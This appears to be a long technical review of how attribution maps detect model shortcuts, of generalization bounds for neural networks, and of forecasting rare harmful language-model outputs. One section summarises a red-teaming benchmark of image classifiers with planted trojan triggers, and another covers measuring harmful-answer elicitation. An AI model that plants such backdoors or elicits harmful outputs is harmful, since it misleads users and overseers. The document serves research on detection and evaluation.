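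The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants learned in advance that the model might use a shortcut. They rated models on the same five-point scale as before, and a low rating for a faulty model counts as a success. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tried listing the most influential training examples and using TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names, such as "stripes".

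| What participants saw | Median rating of the faulty model, not warned | Median rating, warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made the unwarned participants more hesitant, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3, a difference the study reports as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and no unwarned group rejected the faulty model. Among the warned groups, only the one given TCAV rejected it.

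Other user studies give mixed results. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found that maps were no more helpful than similar training images when people judged image classifications. On a hard task with dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the model alone.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a better result, for a fault caused by missing values in the data. Each condition had 20 online workers, and each worker saw 15 cases. One method tested was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features by averaging each feature's contribution over many combinations. Workers who saw SHAP scores consistently beat those who saw only predictions, but workers who saw LIME's explanations did not. The groups were small, but the SHAP result is the kind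 of evidence required for the third level of help, in which a method beats a simple baseline at exposing a fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion about unsuspected shortcuts. It claims that some explanations may be effective for finding them, and offers a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. A method can score well without changing users' decisions, which the 200-person study measured.

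### A benchmark of hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used faults that were harder to find by chance. Their benchmark is a classifier of ImageNet photographs with 12 planted trojans, which are hidden rules that make the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Some triggers are small patches pasted onto the image, some are a visual style applied to the whole image, and some are ordinary objects already in the photograph.

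"Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools" tested 16 attribution methods on models with planted trojans, using images that already contained the trigger. The maps only had to highlight the trigger, but the methods still often failed, and many did no better than an edge detector. A real investigation would be harder, because anyone who has a picture of the trigger has already found most of the fault.

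Casper and colleagues blame attribution methods' reliance on a data set. These methods explain a model's response to images that the user supplies, so they cannot reveal a trigger that none of those images contains. The researchers therefore also tested seven methods that synthesize images to elicit a chosen response from the model, along with two new variants of the best one. These methods can produce something like the trigger without being given an image that contains it.

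### Why a map cannot show what is absent

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) show the same limitation with a much simpler fault. They trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows. When they applied Grad-CAM to one of these mistakes, it highlighted the sheep. The network made this mistake because the square was missing, and a map of the test image cannot highlight something absent from it.

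Suppose a model with two inputs computes its score for "sheep" as $S = 1\cdot(\text{sheep shape}) + 3\cdot(\text{red square})$. A picture with a sheep and no square has the inputs $(1,0)$, and gradient times input returns $(1,0)$, which attributes the whole score to the sheep shape. The plain gradient is $(1,3)$ and would reveal the shortcut here. In a deep network, however, the units that detect the square may be inactive when it is absent, and an inactive ReLU unit passes no gradient back to the pixels.

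Bacha and George therefore look for the cause in the training images. They measure the influence of a training example on a test example by how well the two loss gradients line up:

$$I(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

If the loss gradients of two examples point the same way, a training step on one also reduces the loss on the other. Taking the gradient of this influence score with respect to the training image's pixels gives a saliency map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were of sheep with red squares, and the new maps highlighted the squares.

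Bacha and George tested the maps on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. They kept only the 20 percent of a training image's pixels that the map scored highest and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20 percent. So the maps find influential pixels, but Bacha and George planted the red square themselves and did not test whether someone who didn't know about it would notice it.

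### An impossibility theorem

Better maps of the same kind may not solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that any method that is complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at showing a user how a model behaves near a given input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. For SHAP, the baseline output is usually an average over many reference inputs. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models, $f+g$, are its scores for $f$ plus its scores for $g$.

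An example with two models, each with a single input, shows what goes wrong. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the user wants to know whether increasing the input slightly would raise the output.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $f(x)=x$ | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B: $f(x)=3x$ up to $x=\tfrac12$, then $2-x$ | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for both models, but increasing the input raises A's output and lowers B's. For model B, integrated gradients gets 1 by averaging slopes of 3 and −1. Any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both models, so it is right about only one of them. In general, such a rule's rates of correctly answering "yes" and correctly answering "no" add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which a coin flip also achieves. With several inputs, the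 theorem uses linearity to extend the argument to each of them.

The theorem applies only if the class of possible models is rich enough to contain pairs like A and B. Neural networks with ReLU units qualify, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. The theorem also describes the worst case and does not establish how often trained networks behave like B. Someone who knew that a model changed smoothly between the baseline and the input could learn more from its attributions. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. The gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which is the right answer for a very small change.

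Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to state exactly what they want to know and then query the model. In the example, computing $f(1.1)$ answers the question. This advice works less well for faults the user doesn't suspect, because the user doesn't know which query to run.

### The horse tag

The best-known success of attribution maps came from looking at many of them together. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an older type of image classifier, not a deep network, that accurately recognized horses in a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a lower corner, and the classifier was relying on it. When the team removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it reported a horse.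 The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people.

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, makes a map $h_i$ of every image with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), computes how similar each pair of maps is, for instance as $\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and sorts the maps into clusters. Images that the model classifies by a tag in one corner form their own cluster, because their maps all highlight that corner. A person can then look at a few examples from each cluster instead of thousands of maps.

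SpRAy avoids two of the difficulties described above. The user does not have to suspect the tag in advance, and the tagged images are already in the collection. The team also confirmed the fault, which nobody had planted, by changing the images, so the conclusion did not depend on the maps alone. But the demonstration did not compare SpRAy with a simpler search, such as asking someone to look through the horse pictures for anything odd.

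*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of its data sets had 1,000 images and a shortcut that agreed with the right answer 98 percent of the time in at least one class. A typical group of training images therefore had only eight exceptions to the shortcut, with two more for validation. SpRAy had to label which images contained the shortcut so that other methods could use the labels to correct the model.

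SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions of the data sets. On synthetic images of squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background, the labels were almost perfect. On photographs of faces with a watermark that was more opaque for smiling people, only 20 percent of the images in one of the small groups had the right label. On photographs in which gender was a shortcut for hair colour, it produced nothing usable. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on plots of the maps. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have obtained the same results.

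SpRAy also picked out patterns the researchers were not looking for, such as a black bar across some pictures of healthy tissue in a cancer data set. They count this as a distraction because it hid the shortcut they wanted to recover. It might be useful to somebody searching for unknown faults, but the researchers did not test whether the model relied on the bar.

The table shows the results of two correction methods on the five versions with usable labels. Each figure is the average accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores about 50 in the symmetric versions. RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty for responding to the shortcut, and needs labels marking which images contain it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the model's answer changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class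 has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data.

| Data set | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Cancer tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
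| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD was the most accurate method on six of the nine versions when the other methods had true labels. Delzer and Bender conclude that corrections based on explanations generally work better than other corrections. This only weakly supports saliency maps, because CFKD uses altered images and no attribution maps. Its teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. The maps contributed through SpRAy, and on the follicle images RR-ClArC made the model worse when it used SpRAy's labels. Some of these differences may be noise, because the smallest groups had only two validation images.

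Researchers still use maps to look for shortcuts. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, study networks that divide an image into 196 patches. They delete one patch at a time, record how much the model's confidence drops, and compare the drops inside and outside a box drawn around the object. They report that models often rely on watermarks and backgrounds in some ImageNet classes. Deleting a patch is safer than painting it black, which can itself mislead a model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example in which a model changes its answer on a brain scan from "tumor" to "healthy" after they black out irrelevant regions, even though the tumour is still visible. LIME and SHAP compute their scores from similarly altered inputs.

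### Gradient attribution inside language models

Researchers have had more success applying the same mathematics inside language models. They score the model's internal units instead of its input, and can check each score by changing the unit.

The direct check is called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". She then repeats the first run, but replaces one unit's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from the second run, and measures the change in a quantity $m$, such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". This takes a separate run for every unit, which is slow for a large model. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) proposed estimating all the effects at once with a gradient:

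$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a'-a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is gradient times input, with a difference in place of the input. It takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however many units there are. The researcher can check the estimates by patching the units with the highest scores.

Attribution patching has the same saturation problem as gradient maps. Suppose $m = \min(a,1)$, and patching replaces $a=3$ with $a'=0$. This lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $a=3$ is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution patching with real patching and found that it missed important units for this reason, and also when positive and negative effects cancelled. The paper proposed corrections for both. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used the idea of integrated gradients and averaged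 the gradient between the two activations. In the example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 3, so its average is $\tfrac13$ and the estimate is $-3\times\tfrac13=-1$, which is correct.

The impossibility theorem covers integrated gradients, but here people use the method only to find out what happens if a unit takes one particular other value, and completeness helps with that. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, found that attribution methods and methods that learn which parts of a language model can be switched off were among the best at locating the parts responsible for a given behaviour.

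In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extend the approach to chains of units. They train a more readable substitute for some of the model's layers, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activity as a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they hold the model's attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. They can then calculate that influence from the first feature's activation and a gradient, and draw the strongest influences as a graph.

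They test the graph by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The method often fails. In an 18-layer model, the substitute model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

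Gradient attribution inside language models has reached the second level of help, because it changes which experiments researchers run. The MIB result does not take it to the third level, because the benchmark tests whether methods can locate the source of a behaviour the researcher has already chosen, not whether they can find a fault that nobody suspects. The image maps did badly at that second task. In 2026, attribution to a language model's input still has the problem with blanked-out evidence. Sridhar and colleagues include a Llama model among those they try to correct, replacing words in medical questions with a placeholder. Patching with activations from a second real prompt avoids the placeholder but can still put the model in a mixed state that no real prompt would produce.

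## Why did generalization bounds say so little about trained networks?

A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on a model's error rate on new data. For most trained networks, that limit has been above 100 percent. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 percent, so the bound is true of every model and gives no information. Since 2017 they have proved much smaller bounds, usually by altering the network or by holding back data to test it on.

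### The simplest bound

Suppose training can return any classifier from a finite list $H$, which somebody fixed before seeing the data. Let $L(h)$ be the true error of a classifier $h$, the chance that it gets a new example wrong, and let $\hat L(h)$ be its error on the $n$ training examples. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the i.i.d. assumption makes the training error an average of $n$ independent trials, like the share of heads in $n$ coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that this average is too low by more than $\varepsilon$:

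$$\Pr\big[L(h)-\hat L(h) > \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

But training chooses the classifier after seeing the data, and may choose one that merely got lucky. To allow for this, we add up the chance of bad luck over the whole list, which gives at most $|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this total equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

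$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A classifier's true error is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the number of classifiers that training could have chosen and shrinks with the number of examples.

For a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, the list has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ entries, so $\ln|H|$ is about 22.2 million. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, has $n = 50{,}000$ training images. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 3, and the added term is

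$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}200{,}000}{100{,}000}} \approx 15$$

For a network with a million 32-bit parameters trained on 50,000 images, a generalization bound based on counting the possible networks limits the gap between training and test error to about 1,500 percentage points. Reducing that limit to 10 points would take about 1.1 billion training images. With only 50,000 images, the list of possible networks would have to be short enough to identify any one of them with about 1,400 bits, the size of 45 parameters or a 180-character sentence.

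An ordinary test gives a far tighter bound. If $H$ contains only one classifier, $\ln|H|$ is zero, and testing it on 10,000 fresh images bounds its true error to within about 1.2 points of its test error. A bound computed from the training data should be judged against this result.

The finite-class bound is a uniform convergence bound, which means it holds for all the classifiers in $H$ at once. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that for infinite classes, the theory replaces the number of classifiers with a capacity, which measures how flexibly the class can fit any possible sample. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. A class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its capacity is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is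 smaller. The capacity of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so this guarantee also weakens as networks get larger.

### Networks that memorize random labels

A network's parameter count might overstate what it can learn in training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard networks on CIFAR-10 after giving every training image a random label. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for networks trained without the usual techniques for discouraging memorization.

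| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three layers | 1.74 million | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a test accuracy of 10 percent is no better than guessing. The networks fitted random labels almost as completely as the true ones, and training took only a little longer. They also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. On ImageNet, Inception v3 fitted 95.20 percent of more than a million random labels.

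These results show that a bound on true error is uninformative if the term it adds to training error depends only on the network's architecture and the number of examples. On random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of zero and a true error of about 90 percent, so a valid bound must add at least about 90 percentage points. It must add the same amount when the network is trained on true labels, where the actual gap between training and true error is about 14 points.

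Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion for the VC dimension and for Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can match random labels on a given set of images, and here it is close to its maximum. They also rule out uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's result can change when one example is replaced. Uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels, so it has the same value for the network that generalizes and the one that performs at chance.

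Another common explanation was regularization, or techniques that discourage complicated solutions. But the small Inception network generalized well without two of these techniques, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the training images. Using both raised its test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. Inception v3 still memorized about 90 percent of the random ImageNet labels with its regularizers on.

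The classical bounds still hold. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) notes that a uniform convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

### Restricting the list to what training finds

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that shortening the list, a natural fix, can fail even if it leaves exactly the classifiers that training produces on real data.

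One of their examples is a linear classifier whose inputs contain a signal that reveals the class and a great many coordinates of random noise. The classifier learns the signal but also memorizes the noise in the training examples. Suppose the signal always adds 1 to the score for the correct class, and a positive score means a correct answer. On a training example, the memorized noise adds another 3, for a total of 4. The noise in a fresh example is unrelated to the memorized noise, so it adds roughly 0. The score is then about 1, and the answer is still correct.

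If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the memorized noise contributes −3, the total is −2, and the classifier misclassifies every example. The noise is symmetric, so this reversed set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to cover every classifier on the list for nearly every sample that might be drawn, including this classifier on the reversed set. Its error on that set is 100 percent and its true error is close to zero, so the bound must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points, even though every classifier on the list generalizes well.

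Nagarajan and Kolter showed that two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, fail on examples constructed for that purpose. This doesn't prove that every such bound must fail on photographs or text. They also found that some published bounds grew as the training set grew, while the actual test error fell.

### Bounds that depend on the network found

The finite-class bound adds the same term for every classifier on the list. A researcher can instead give each classifier a probability $P(h)$ before seeing the data, called the prior, and allow a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$ for that classifier. The same derivation then gives

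$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The researcher can also fix a code in advance and set $P(h) = 2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the number of bits $h$ takes in that code. Then $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} = b\ln 2$, and the result is called a compression bound. For a network with a million parameters, the added term is 10 percentage points if somebody can compress the network to 1,400 bits without losing accuracy.

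PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to a random choice among networks. After training, the researcher picks a distribution $Q$ over networks, usually the trained weights with random noise added. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard form, which for error rates reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,L(h) \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

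The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on the trained weights $w$ and a starting point $w_0$ respectively, it equals $\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. For weights that moved a distance of 10, noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a divergence of 5,000 and, with 50,000 examples, an added term of about 22 percentage points. Doubling the noise halves this term, but the network then makes more mistakes. The guarantee also covers only the noisy network, whose weights are drawn afresh at random.

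The bounds are loose partly because they depend on which weights represent the network, even when different weights give the same outputs. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes the divergence. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) searched for the rescaling that minimizes the divergence. This typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bounds to about half, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

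### What researchers altered to get smaller bounds

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) obtained an informative PAC-Bayes bound for a deep network by adding noise to its weights and optimizing the noisy version for the bound. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) went further and used a PAC-Bayes bound as the training objective. Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) compressed the network instead, and scaled the method to ImageNet. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained only a few numbers, which move all the weights together along fixed directions, and then rounded those numbers to take up few bits.

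Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, collected the results for MNIST, the set of handwritten digits.

| Work | Measured error | Bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy (2017) | about 2.5% | about 17% | A network with noisy weights |
| Zhou and colleagues (2019) | about 1% | about 46% | A compressed network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | A network with noisy weights |
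| Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | about 1% | 11.6% | A network trained along a few directions and rounded |

Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and the bounds were higher for harder images. The 2022 compression method gave an error bound of 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 94.6 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, so guessing would give an error of 99 percent.

In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. One of their methods, SubLoRA, represents the changes to a model's weights with small matrices and compresses those. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) object that the resulting guarantees apply to the altered models, and that compression sometimes produces poor models. Such a bound does not limit how differently the original model might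 behave.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) avoids altering the model by training only the prompt. The weights of Gemini 2.0 Flash stay fixed, and the prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. On a hate speech recognition task, a search that minimized the bound chose the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2 percent and a bound of 46.8 percent. A search for accuracy alone chose a much longer prompt, which had a test error of 14.1 percent and a vacuous bound of 163 percent. The guarantee covers only the choice of prompt and does not explain why the model itself generalizes.

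### Bounds for unmodified networks

Bazinet and colleagues connect the original network $f$ to a simpler surrogate $h$ that has a good bound of its own. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$L(f) \le L(h) + \Pr[f \text{ and } h \text{ disagree}]$$

Estimating the second term requires examples that neither network trained on, but they don't need labels. The table gives their bounds in percent for unmodified networks with test errors of 0.5 percent on MNIST and 5.8 percent on CIFAR-10.

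| Bound based on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 314 million | $3.8\times10^{21}$ |
| A division of the inputs into regions | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| A compressed surrogate | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| A surrogate with noisy weights | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| A surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.8 | 17.4 |

The best result in each column comes from a surrogate trained on some of the data and tested on the rest, which is an ordinary test with an extra term for disagreement. The other surrogates also depend heavily on held-back data. For the compressed one on CIFAR-10, the team first trained a network on half of the training set, then used the other half to fit and evaluate a small addition. The addition that gave the best bound took up only about 30 bytes and barely improved the network, if at all. Nearly everything the surrogate had learned came from examples that weren't used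 to calculate the bound, so the calculation was mostly a test of a finished network on fresh data.

The certificate by Göring and colleagues has a similar basis. They divide the training data into five parts and train an extra network on each combination of four. They then predict the label of each image in the remaining part by a vote among the training images that the extra network represents most similarly. The bound adds the error rate of this vote, the rate at which the vote disagrees with the extra network, and the rate at which the extra network disagrees with the original. For a ResNet-50, the bound is 12.4 percent on CIFAR-10, where the test error is 4.3 percent, and 44.6 percent on CIFAR-100, where the test error is 19.4 percent.

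Since the held-back images have labels, we could instead count the extra network's mistakes on them directly. Those mistakes cannot outnumber the vote's errors plus the disagreements, so the direct count would give a bound at least as tight. The longer route is more useful for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushed apart a network's representations of images from the same class, training accuracy stayed near 100 percent, but test accuracy and the vote's accuracy both collapsed.

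Than and Phan claim a bound that needs no surrogate and can use the training set alone. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and compute the added term from the number of training images in each. They report informative bounds for 30 ImageNet models. For one ResNet-50 with a test error of 23.9 percent, the bound is 49.8 percent with randomly placed regions and 39.6 percent with regions based on separate validation images.

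The random-label experiment gives a reason to doubt this claim. With randomly placed regions, the bound for each of the 30 models is its training error plus the same 36.7 points, because that amount doesn't depend on what the model learned. The Inception v3 network that memorized random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8 percent, so its bound would be about 41.5 percent. Its true error must be about 99.9 percent, because it can only guess among 1,000 labels. The theorem explicitly covers models that depend on the training data, including this one, so it cannot hold as stated. This objection is an inference from the figures in the two papers, not a published refutation.

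### Do the measures rank networks correctly?

A bound that is far too high could still be useful if it were higher for whichever of two networks generalized worse. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared how well over 40 measures, some taken from bounds and others from empirical observation, ranked the networks by generalization gap. Some measures based on the size of the weights wrongly gave higher values to networks that generalized better. Measures derived from PAC-Bayes bounds were among the more promising.

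Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many of these measures are fragile, meaning that they change greatly after small changes in training that hardly affect the test error. Their main example is the path norm, which combines the products of weights along every route from input to output. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing with two common versions of gradient descent. With the first, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the second, at the same step size, it was near 0.1 and rose and fell irregularly. When they reduced the second version's step size tenfold, the path norm was again above 100,000.

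One of the most trusted PAC-Bayes measures was more stable, but it gave nearly identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the test errors differed widely. A measure can also be stable without being useful. The number of parameters hardly varies with the training settings, but the bound of 1,500 percent was based on it.

Zhang and Louis accept that a measure may change with the training method, since the method can affect how well a network generalizes. They object only when the measure changes and the test error doesn't. They had better results with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data. It ranked the three data sets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. But they computed it using the theory of infinitely wide networks, so it cannot reflect the choice of training method or the features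 that a real network learns.

### Do compression bounds explain why large networks generalize?

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) found that large networks compress much further than previously shown. It concluded that a network generalizes because training finds a simple solution, however many parameters the network has. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues reported that larger language models were more compressible than smaller ones and had better bounds. They also argued that an explanation should use a prior chosen without the data. This requirement excludes the surrogates that had learned nearly everything before the calculation began.

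Compression bounds pass the random-label test that the classical bounds failed. Reproducing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about $50{,}000\times\log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits, whatever the network's size. For a network that memorized them, the term the bound adds to training error is therefore at least 107 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network that learned a real pattern can have a much shorter description, which makes the term much smaller.

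Zhang and Louis reply that the 2022 bound mostly measures how well the networks were compressed. When they separated the bound into its parts, they found that most of it was the training error of the compressed network. That error was large and grew with the number of training examples until it was close to the test error, whereas the original networks usually have a training error near zero. The divergence from the prior, which is supposed to measure complexity, stayed almost flat as the training set grew and was much the same for digits and photographs.

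This objection weakens the 2022 explanation considerably, because the bound describes a different network from the accurate one people wanted to understand. It doesn't affect the more general point about random labels. A short description guarantees a small generalization gap if the code is fixed in advance.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related criticism of the idea that networks generalize because training favors simple models. The classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas this idea relies on a property of the individual model, such as small weights, that is labeled simplicity without proof that it leads to good generalization. Compression bounds do include a proof, but they take the trained network's compressibility as given. Why gradient descent finds compressible networks remains unexplained. Göring and colleagues leave open the equivalent question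 for their certificate, which is how training places images of the same class close together.

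## Would a tight bound have made a model safe?

If the bounds had been tight, every trained network would have come with a proven limit only a percentage point or two above its true error. A developer would then have known how often the network errs on new data from the same source as its training data, which she can already find out by testing it on examples kept out of training.

### What a held-out test already gives

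With 10,000 fresh examples, the limit on true error is 1.2 percentage points above the test error, as calculated earlier, regardless of the network's size.

A test set loses some of its value with reuse. If the developer tests 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, she has chosen from a list after seeing the data, so the finite-class bound applies with $|H| = 1{,}000$. The margin is still only about 2.2 percentage points.

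If a bound could be computed from the training data, the developer could train on every labelled example instead of setting some aside for testing. This would matter most where examples are scarce, as in a hospital that has only 200 test cases of a rare disease and so gets a margin of 8.7 points. A bound could also help explain why the network generalizes, which a test score cannot do. But a company with plenty of data would learn almost nothing new from it about how often its model errs.

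### Failures too rare to appear in a test

An error rate is an average in which a catastrophic answer counts the same as a harmless mistake. Safety often depends on failures too rare to noticeably change the average.

Suppose a failure has probability $p$ on each use. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$, which falls below 5 percent once $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3$. So if no failures occur, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

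| Trials without a failure | Limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The square-root bounds do much worse here. A developer would need about 1.5 trillion examples to get the margin of a held-out test down to one in a million. A compression bound of the same form would need as many, even if the network compressed to nothing. Sharper versions exist for networks that make no training errors, but at best they match the rule of three.

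Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. To get more information from each query, the group, mostly at Anthropic, measured the probability that it would produce a harmful answer (its "elicitation probability"), rather than recording only whether it did. Even if each of 500,000 queries has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the probability that at least one will do so is above 99 percent.

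The method extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$, and they fit the curve to the ten highest values. Suppose $-\ln Q$ is 10 for the top query in 100 and 5 for the top query in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then halves $-\ln Q$, which gives the following forecast.

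| Top query in | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005 percent |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 0.7 percent |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8 percent |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29 percent |

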